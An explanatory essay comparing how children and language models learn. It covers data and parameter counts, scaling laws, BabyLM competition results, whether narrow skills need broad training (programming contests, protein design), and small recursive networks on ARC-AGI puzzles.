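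Eldan and Li put "understanding" in quotation marks when they compared their models with children, but others were less careful. In slides for a talk on their own study, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick collected descriptions of such models as "mimicking human acquisition" and coming of age on a diet of children's stories.

Li and colleagues warn against treating their network as a model of a child, and its results in division show why. It was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, even though children have to learn single-digit division first.

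## Children and language models: how much data, how large a network

The ratio of a child's data to a language model's changes by many orders of magnitude depending on what one counts, and on some counts the child has had more. In words, the child has had far less. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12, which is the size of the reduced TinyStories set, and large language models train on roughly 100,000 times as many. Many people conclude from figures like these that children learn far more efficiently than machines.

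### Words heard and words read

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues estimate in *Bigger is not always better* (2025) that a child is exposed to 3 to 7 million words a year. Meta trained Llama 3, a general-purpose model from 2024, on up to 15 trillion tokens. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so this is about 11 trillion words. The table assumes that the child's yearly rate stays constant.

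| Age | Words heard | Llama 3's words for each word heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–14 million | 800,000–1.9 million |
| 5 | 15–35 million | 320,000–750,000 |
| 12 | 36–84 million | 130,000–310,000 |
| 20 | 60–140 million | 80,000–190,000 |

The last row leaves out reading. An hour a day at 250 words a minute would add about 5.5 million words a year, so the true figure for a 20-year-old who reads a lot could be up to twice as high.

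Other estimates differ a good deal. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, writes that children in their first years hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 3,000 a day, a child would have heard 5.5 million words by the age of five. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give about 50 million for the same age. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. But even a billion words is less than a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Llama 3.

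Much of that text has no counterpart in a child's life, though. Computer code made up 17 percent of Llama 3's training data, and the rest included many languages. Llama 3 can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which a five-year-old can't. Part of the extra text therefore gave the model knowledge a child doesn't have, and only the rest made up for slow learning.

### Counting what a child sees

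Children also see, hear and touch things. A common rough estimate puts sensory input at 100 million bits a second, most of it through the eyes. With 12 waking hours a day, a four-year-old has received

$$10^8\times 3{,}600\times 12\times 365\times 4\approx 6.3\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A token is about four characters of 8 bits each, so Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about $4.8\times10^{14}$ bits. Measured in bits, the four-year-old has received 13 times as much data as Llama 3, even though Llama 3 received at least 400,000 times as many words.

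The estimate of 100 million bits is uncertain. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) estimates that a human retina transmits about 10 million bits a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) puts the input to all the senses at about a billion bits a second. It also estimates that people's actions, in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, convey only about 10 bits a second.

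| What one counts | Bits per second | Bits by age four | Compared with Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senses, high estimate | 1 billion | $6.3\times10^{16}$ | 130 times as much |
| All senses, common estimate | 100 million | $6.3\times10^{15}$ | 13 times as much |
| One retina | 10 million | $6.3\times10^{14}$ | 1.3 times as much |
| Information in a person's actions | 10 | $6.3\times10^{8}$ | about 760,000 times less |

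The last row shows how little of the sensory stream a person acts on, though it doesn't measure how much they learn from it. Most of the stream is also redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives billions of bits but learns almost nothing, because each moment looks like the one before. Text is much less redundant, since people usually write to tell someone something.

Visual data also can't explain how children learn to talk, because children born blind still become fluent speakers. Sight matters more for knowing what words refer to.

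### Video from one child's head

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested how much of this word learning is possible from a child's own surroundings. They used recordings from a camera that one child occasionally wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 percent of his waking hours in that period and yielded about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by his parents.

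One part of the network turned a frame into a list of numbers, and another part turned an utterance into a list of the same length. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. The training data didn't label which object a word referred to, so the network could learn "ball" only because balls were in view more often than usual when someone said the word.

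In the main test, the network received one word and four frames and had to pick the frame that showed the object the word named. It was right 61.6 percent of the time on 22 words, where guessing would give 25 percent. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7 percent. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the network's accuracy fell to about chance.

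This is impressive for 61 hours of video, but the test frames came from the same child's recordings, so the ball in the test may well have been the same ball as in the training data. The network got only 34.7 percent right when tested on objects pictured against a white background, which often looked quite different from those in the child's home. It also had one advantage over a child, because the transcripts gave it separate words instead of a stream of sound.

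### The scaling law at both ends

What is the difference in text worth to a network? A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known version is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the average penalty per token, calculated as in training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training text. $E$ is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

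Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 networks. They obtained $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$. A child's 100 million words are about 133 million tokens. For a network with 120 million parameters, the prediction is

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(1.2\times10^{8})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.33\times10^{8})^{0.28}}\approx 1.69+0.73+2.18=4.60$$

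The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, its prediction is $1.69+0.05+0.08=1.82$. An error of 4.60 means that the network typically gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, and an error of 1.82 means 16 percent. Mixing the two sizes with the two amounts of text shows which difference matters more:

| | 133 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
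| 120 million parameters | 4.60 | 2.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.92 | 1.82 |

Giving the small network the larger text improves it by 2.10, while enlarging the network and keeping the text at a child's amount improves it by only 0.68. But progress through text alone is slow, since halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text ($2^{1/0.28}\approx 12$).

These predictions fall outside the range in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula. Their networks had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The child's amount of text is 1/38 of the bottom of that token range, and Llama 3's is 30 times the top. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same data and got rather different constants, including a $B$ of about 2,085. Their version gives 4.79 and 1.89 for the two examples, which is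 broadly similar, but a second fit to the same data can't show that the formula holds so far outside it.

The least believable figure is the 3.92 for a huge network trained on a child's amount of text. In the formula, adding parameters always helps, but a real network of that size would probably memorize so little text, just as the larger chess networks overfitted on 10,000 games. The formula also assumes that the network sees each token about once, whereas researchers with little text usually train on it several times.

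Next-token error is also a poor measure of what a child has learned. In *Language Models are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people predict the next token less accurately than even fairly small language models. Adults evidently become competent speakers without being good at the task that defines $L$.

### What evolution supplied

Natural selection has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn does not start from random connections. In Chollet's formula, this inherited structure counts as priors. If much of the learning happened during evolution, a child's 100 million words are only the last part of a much longer process.

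*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, argues that inherited linguistic data cannot explain the gap between children and language models. The human genome holds only about 700 megabytes of raw information and has to specify the whole body, while a network with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16,000 megabytes. Genes also do not vary with the language a child will speak. The essay concludes that evolution more likely gave people a capacity to learn than a store of linguistic data.

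The genome seems too small to store much data, but an inherited capacity to learn can replace a great deal of it. The model BPL needed far fewer alphabets than ordinary networks because its designers had built in a few facts about pens and strokes, which take up very little space. The size of the genome limits how many facts evolution could pass on, but not how much experience those facts save. If we counted the experience evolution needed to find them, we would also have to count engineers' decades of failed experiments on the machine's side.

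Linguists have long argued about how specific these priors are. Noam Chomsky's argument from the "poverty of the stimulus" holds that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so they must have innate constraints that rule out the others. If a network without such constraints learned the same grammar from the same amount of language, that would show the constraints aren't necessary. Llama 3 can't settle this, because its 15 trillion tokens of training data may include plenty of examples that children never hear, and probably include some linguistics textbooks.

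### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes that advantage. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers supply a collection of text, but entrants may use their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 collection, which includes 28 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million of children's stories and 22 million of film subtitles. Most of the rest is simple encyclopedia text and adult conversation.

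The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

| System | Training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
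| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| One person at a time | not counted | about 90% |
| Several people's answers combined | not counted | 96% |

*AI Learning Efficiency* also contends that current language models are fundamentally unable to learn language from only millions of tokens. These scores show that the claim is too strong, at least for grammar. Going from 10 to 100 million words adds only five points, so a network learns most of what BLiMP tests quite early. ELC-BERT's slight lead over Llama 2 should be read with caution, because probabilities depend on what a sentence means as well as on its grammar. On a set of language-understanding tasks, Llama 2 scored 84 and ELC-BERT scored 78.

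The successful entries changed how the network learns. Llama and GPT models predict each word from the words before it. ELC-BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and GPT-BERT trains on both tasks. Models that use both sides do better on grammar tests, as Bazin and colleagues point out, but they are a less plausible model of a child, who hears the words of a sentence in order. Many entrants presented the text in order of difficulty, roughly as children encounter it, but this brought only marginal gains.

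ELC-BERT was also trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of over 45 billion words. A child who hears 7 million words a year would need more than 6,000 years to hear that many. When Wilcox and colleagues cut the training to 20 passes, the scores dropped only slightly. Since 2025 the competition's rules have capped the total, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit. Children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but the organizers judged hundreds of exact repetitions implausible.

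### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress under the new limit has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared the new entries with GPT-BERT, retrained under the same limit. In the 100-million-word track, GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry that hid difficult words more often than easy ones beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar, but all scored below both that model and people on language understanding.

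Networks did worse on tests of conversation. In a study described by Charpentier and colleagues, Askari and colleagues tested whether networks could detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Networks trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

Most BabyLM entries learn by passively predicting text, whereas a child talks to people and gets answers. Mayer Martins and colleagues therefore let a small network practice storytelling:

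1. They trained it in the usual way on BabyLM text.
2. The network continued an opening about a faraway land, up to 100 tokens.
3. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rated the story for readability, coherence and creativity, with 0 to 3 points for each.
4. Training adjusted the network so that highly rated stories became more likely. This happened 331,200 times.

A network that had read 90 million words before this practice ended up with better ratings than one that had read 500 million words without it. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of interaction replaced 410 million words of reading. The million comes to about three words for each of 331,200 stories, which matches the three ratings. That count is generous because it leaves out the stories the network wrote and the trillions of tokens used to train the teacher. The same teacher also gave the final ratings,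 so the network may partly have learned what that teacher rates highly. Better evidence comes from a separate test of keeping track of objects as they moved between boxes, where practice raised the score of the most thoroughly trained network from 30.3 to 33.1 percent.

Interaction and images have not helped much in the competition. By 2026, no entry that learned from a teacher had beaten the best text-only entries, and none that learned from images had beaten the organizers' baselines. Choshen and colleagues ended the separate tracks for both and allow images and teachers in the main tracks instead.

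The BabyLM organizers also added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In October 2026, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reported a model that ranked first in this track when it was submitted, 11 points above the baseline. A large language model had summarized the English training text and translated it into the other two languages. As with TinyStories, the word count leaves out the text the large model was trained on. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a network trained only on French that scored 86 percent on a test of Quebec French grammar. In May 2026, the best BabyLM grammar scores were 81 percent for English, from an entry in the 100-million-word English track, and 82 percent for Dutch and 79 percent for Chinese, each with 50 million words. These scores are not directly comparable because each language has its own test.

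A model developed by an autonomous AI research system led the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists its overall score as 42.25, but this is an average of nine very different measures, so the individual scores are more informative. The leading entries got 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP, lower than GPT-BERT in 2024, probably in part because of the cap on repetition. On questions about everyday physical actions they got 36 to 41 percent, while guessing would give 37.5. A network seems to learn a fair amount of grammar from ten million words of text, but almost nothing about how objects behave.

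Bazin and colleagues reviewed what these results mean for Chomsky's argument. Wilcox and colleagues had found that the 2023 entries did as well on the constructions that figure in the debate as on the rest of BLiMP. But on a newer test that concentrates on these constructions, a network trained on 10 million words got 65 percent and was hardly better than chance at forming questions. Training it on 50 million words did not help with questions, although Bazin and colleagues estimate that a child has heard that many by the age of five, when children's grammar is close to an adult's. The evidence so far does not show that children could learn grammar without innate constraints. It does not show that they need such constraints either, because a better network might succeed without them.

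The review also found that the kind of text a network is trained on hardly matters. Networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which collects child-appropriate text in 45 languages, cites similar findings for English, French and German. Speech to children may contain as much grammar as an encyclopedia, or children may get something from it that a network cannot, such as knowing who is speaking and what the speaker is pointing at.

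### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons influence each other. A model's parameters are more like synapses than neurons, since most parameters set the strength of a connection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, but developers of open models do.

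| Network | Parameters | Synapses in a brain for each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 28 million | 3.6 million |
| BabyLM baseline (GPT-BERT) | 120 million | 830,000 |
| Chess network without search | 270 million | 370,000 |
| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 250 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | 100 |

Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, so even a single model can have two sizes.

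A synapse and a parameter differ in how much information they store and in how they work. Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's brain and could distinguish about 26 sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits of information. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, although they can usually round it to far fewer without much loss. But a synapse does more than hold one number. Its strength changes over milliseconds as well as years, and it responds to several chemical signals. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, while the wiring of a typical network stays fixed and only its parameters change. A network applies the same parameters to every token it reads, whereas a synapse acts only at its own place in the brain.

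Estimates that count operations instead of connections are also uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. They gave only an 80 percent chance that the rate for a machine with general human-level ability would fall within a factor of 10,000 of this estimate in either direction.

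Comparing the small networks in the table with a whole brain raises another problem, because each network does only one job. A grandmaster's brain has 370,000 synapses for every parameter of the chess network, but it also keeps the grandmaster breathing, recognizes faces and remembers the way home. About 69 billion of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Nobody knows how many synapses a person uses for chess. Dividing the total among 10,000 skills would give each one 10 billion synapses, but skills don't have separate shares of the brain. A person uses the same eyesight to read a chessboard and a map, and the same memory to recall openings and birthdays.

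### Whether to use the counts at all

The best reason to count words is that test scores alone don't show how a skill was acquired. Children and large models differ so much in the number of words they learn from that the gap would remain even if either count were off by a factor of ten. A fixed word limit also makes experiments possible, and these have shown that a network can learn most of BLiMP from 10 million words and that repeating the text hundreds of times adds little.

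These counts mislead when people reduce them to a single judgment of efficiency. The word count leaves out everything a child sees, the sensory count includes much that teaches a child nothing, and neither accounts for evolution. Comparing parameters with synapses is weaker still, because the units differ and no one can say which part of the brain to include. That comparison does rule out the careless inference that a small network that plays chess or writes stories holds a person's abilities in a tiny space.

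*AI Learning Efficiency* argues from the word count that larger language models will not become generally intelligent, because intelligence includes the ability to learn and a system that needs billions of tokens therefore lacks general intelligence. But the count covers only a model's first training. A trained general-purpose model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, much as an adult learns a card game in minutes after decades of other experience. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network needed for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than any BabyLM entry is allowed to train on. A model may therefore need a large amount of text early on to learn quickly later. To compare the two at that stage, one would give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar task and count the examples each needs.

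## Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

Training a system only on examples of the one job it will do has worked for chess moves and for toddlers' stories. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for mathematics and computer code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a specialized system usually start from a general-purpose model and train it further. They may do this only for convenience, since one large model can serve many purposes, but a network may also be unable to learn some narrow skills well without training on other things first.

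### Odd and even numbers of ones

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test the second possibility. A network receives a row of ones and zeros. Each basic skill has its own few positions in the row, and the network must determine whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. It learns which positions matter from examples with correct answers. Control bits at the front of the row indicate which skill to use. When several control bits are on, the network must determine whether the total number of ones at all those skills' positions is odd or even.

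Suppose the row is 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1. Skill A uses positions 1, 4 and 6, and skill B uses positions 2, 3 and 8.

| Control bits | Skill | Digits to count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |
| 0 1 | B | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| 1 1 | A and B combined | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 5 | Odd |

There is a shortcut for the combined task. An odd number plus an even number is always odd, so a network that already has the answers for A and B doesn't need to look at the six digits again. If $a$ and $b$ are the two answers, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the combined answer is

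$$y=(a+b)\bmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2.

In the main experiment, the row had 64 digits. Each of the four basic tasks used four positions, and a combined task used all 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each from a different random start, on an equal mixture of the four basic tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task. When the training data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 did.

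The networks that succeeded usually needed fewer than 200 million examples. Only a fifth of these, or 40 million, were examples of the combined task. The networks with narrow training saw 50 times as many and still failed.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because being nearly right doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half of the answers right, since the missing digit is as likely to be a one as a zero. Training therefore provides almost no information about which way to shift the parameters. The basic tasks have the same problem on a much smaller scale, because there are only 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

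Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network with broad training computes the four basic answers in its first layer and combines them in its second, so it only has to find the parity (whether a count is odd or even) of four numbers instead of 16. Their comparison of network depths supports this. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), 27 learned the combined task, while 19 of 40 with one hidden layer did, and they took much longer. But even these shallower networks learned faster than the ones trained on the combined task alone, so the basic tasks must also help in a way that doesn't depend on passing answers from one layer to the next.

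Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They also note that in many fields, developers can train a good specialized model on data from that field alone. Training a self-driving car, for instance, doesn't require a huge collection of text.

The "broad" training in this experiment was also fairly narrow, since it covered only the four parts of the combined task. The result is good evidence that a network may need practice on the components of a skill. The experiment didn't test whether unrelated material helps, such as whether training on recipes helps a model write code.

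### Common skills come first

An earlier account of how networks learn skills suggests the opposite. Michaud and other colleagues had studied a version of the task without combinations, in which the skills were independent and differed only in how often they appeared in the training data. The networks learned common skills before rare ones. They learned each skill fairly suddenly, but their average error over all skills fell smoothly. The researchers conjectured that large language models may learn similarly.

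Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified model. If the skills are numbered from the most common to the rarest, skill $i$ has the frequency

$$P(i)\propto\frac{1}{i^{\,\alpha+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall. With $\alpha=0.6$, the tenth skill is about 40 times rarer than the first and the hundredth about 1,600 times rarer. The strength of a skill after training time $T$, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation, it is

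$$s_i(T)=\frac{1}{1+c\,e^{-r\,P(i)\,T}}$$

Here $c$ depends on how weak the skill is at the start, and $r$ on how large the training steps are. Frequency and training time appear only as a product, so a skill that is 40 times rarer takes 40 times as long to learn.

Rare skills also require more data. If a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill, and the skill makes up one thousandth of the training data, the dataset must contain about a million examples. Rare skills require more parameters too, because in this model a network with room for $N$ skills learns only the $N$ most common ones. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ as the network grows, and to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the number of examples $D$ grows. With $\alpha=0.6$, halving the error takes about 3.2 times as many parameters or 6.3 times as much data. Both relationships are power laws, like the size and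 data terms in the scaling law for language models.

To check the model, Nam and colleagues trained real networks on five skills. They adjusted one number to fit the model to the first skill, and the model then predicted when the other four would appear as training time, data or network size increased.

If only a skill's frequency in the training data mattered, narrow training would always be better. A developer could make a rare skill common by removing everything else from the data, and the network would learn it sooner without using parameters on other things. The smallest *LittleLearner* network is consistent with this, since it did better at elementary-school mathematics when its training text left out algebra and calculus.

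The earlier account fails in the combined-parity experiment. The combined task made up all of the narrow training data and only a fifth of the broad data, so by frequency alone, the narrow networks should have learned it five times as fast. They didn't learn it at all, because they were never trained on its parts separately. In the earlier account, skills don't build on each other, which Michaud and colleagues regard as one of its main limitations. Removing other material from the training data therefore helps if that material only competes for the network's capacity, but hurts if the wanted skill depends on it.

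### A specialist and a generalist in programming contests

Programming contests offer a practical test because a computer can check the solutions. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It developed this ability through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes successful attempts more likely. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 that OpenAI specialized for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The third, o3, is a later general-purpose model.

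To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and added a procedure, designed by people, for choosing which programs to submit:

1. Each IOI problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote software that produced random test inputs, and other software that checked whether these inputs were valid. The procedure kept 256 inputs per subtask.
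3. Programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs went into the same group.
4. The procedure ranked the groups with a learned quality score and subtracted points for failed tests.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Like the human contestants, o1-ioi had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure for choosing submissions didn't pick them out.

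OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, giving it each one whole. OpenAI submitted the 50 attempts out of 1,024 that had used the most computation, rather than using the elaborate procedure. Under the normal submission limit, o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold.

OpenAI also simulated past contests on the programming website Codeforces:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
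|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no long reasoning) | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with only the extra training | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Most of the specialist's advantage over o1 came from the selection procedure, which added 407 points to the rating, compared with 134 from the extra training on programming. The later model o3 developed part of that procedure itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small examples.

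This comparison shows that a specialist's lead over the general-purpose model it came from can disappear within a generation of models. It doesn't show that broad training beats narrow training, because the specialist was itself a broadly trained model with additional practice. OpenAI also used much more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1, and o3's training data for the IOI test was more recent, though it still predated the contest. A test of breadth would need two models with the same amount of training, one of them trained only on programming.

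The contest conditions also gave the systems an advantage over people. o1-ioi had the same time and submission limits as the students, but it wrote 10,000 programs per subtask and then chose among them, which no student could do.

The general training carried over better to related work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems in existing software that a system must fix by changing the code. OpenAI used no special selection procedure on this test, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The procedure built for o1-ioi would be hard to transfer to such work because it depends on contest features such as subtasks, public test cases and many allowed attempts.

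### Designing proteins

Protein design still relies partly on specialized models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so researchers try to design small new proteins, called binders, that attach to a chosen target. Specialized networks trained on known protein structures and sequences have dominated binder design.

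OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) describes how general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for proteins meant to attach to five human proteins. Onava, a partner company, made and tested 322 of the designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets.

*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. Specialized models also handled two important steps. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids for GPT-6.2's shapes, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates before the laboratory made any. The success rate therefore measures GPT-6.2 and the specialized models together. Attaching to a target is also only a first step toward a drug, and OpenAI didn't publish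 how strongly the proteins attach or whether they are toxic.

In other laboratory tests, the models changed existing proteins. When they generated new amino-acid sequences for known structures, the share of designs that attached to their target was 85 percent for one target and 62 percent for another. They also redesigned parts of antibodies, and about two thirds of the new versions still attached to their targets.

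凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent that the developers of the specialized model RFdiffusion reported for their own designs. These rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. The table adds three computer tests from the two news reports.

| Task | General-purpose model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
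| Designing binders (laboratory test) | GPT-6.2 with specialized help: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Designing a protein around a required feature | OpenAI's newest internal model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Predicting how a molecule fits onto a protein | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence (1 is perfect) | OpenAI's best internal model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

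GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the task with a required feature. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorization may have raised some of the scores, because the test structures were public.

The general-purpose models did well when they could state the goal as geometric requirements and search for a solution with code. They did badly at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence. That task probably depends on patterns across huge numbers of known proteins, which a specialized network learns in training and which reasoning can't easily replace. So far, the general models' knowledge of many other subjects has not made up for lacking that training.

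A general-purpose model can also use specialized ones as tools. Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview written instructions on how to run a project to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a target, but suggested no designs. The models researched each target, chose where the binder should attach, installed and ran open-source protein models, and ranked the results. They worked for 24 to 48 hours on each project and made all the design decisions themselves. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and the designs succeeded for 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements.

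The testing company Adaptyv Bio reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (26.8 percent) attached to their targets. That rate was higher than those in the company's own design competitions, one of which had hundreds of expert participants, and more than twice the rate in OpenAI's binder experiment. The targets differed, however, and some are easier than others. In Anthropic's experiment, the general-purpose model planned the project while specialized models did the protein modeling. At present, this seems to work better than having the general-purpose model invent the shapes.

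### Tiny networks on puzzles made to test reasoning

The best case for narrow training comes from a set of puzzles intended to measure general intelligence. Chollet introduced them in 2019 together with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set.

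In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which consisted of two small networks, one of which updated its numbers more often than the other. The model had 27 million parameters, about as many as a TinyStories model. They reported that it scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only 1,000 puzzles.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It did better than several large general-purpose models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had less than a ten-thousandth of their parameters.

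The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organization that runs the ARC contests, describes how TRM works. The network keeps three things in memory: the question $x$, its current answer $y$, and a list of working numbers $z$. It then improves its answer step by step:

1. It updates the working numbers several times, each time using the question, the current answer and the previous working numbers: $z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)$.
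2. It uses the working numbers to revise the answer: $y\leftarrow f(y,z)$.
3. It repeats both steps up to 16 times.

The same small network $f$ does all of this. During training, it receives a penalty after each round of improvement, not just the last, so it learns to correct its earlier mistakes. Repeating the computation gives a two-layer network much of the benefit of a deep one without adding parameters.

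ARC Prize investigated the earlier HRM in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On puzzles that the organization keeps hidden, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, as the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* reports. The investigators then changed or removed parts of the system to find out what mattered:

- The two-speed design hardly mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well.
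- The repeated revision of the answer contributed a lot, especially during training.
- Training on altered copies of each puzzle was essential, but about 300 copies per puzzle were enough, instead of the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues had reported.
- Training on other puzzles helped only a little. Most of the score came from training on the very puzzles used in the test.

Every test puzzle comes with example pairs, and only the answer for the new grid is secret. HRM and TRM both trained on the test puzzles' example pairs, so they had seen examples of each rule before they were tested on it. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that these networks train from scratch on the contest's tasks, and that TRM has a separate learned set of numbers for each task in addition to its 7 million parameters. A trained TRM has no such numbers for a new puzzle, so it needs more training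 first.

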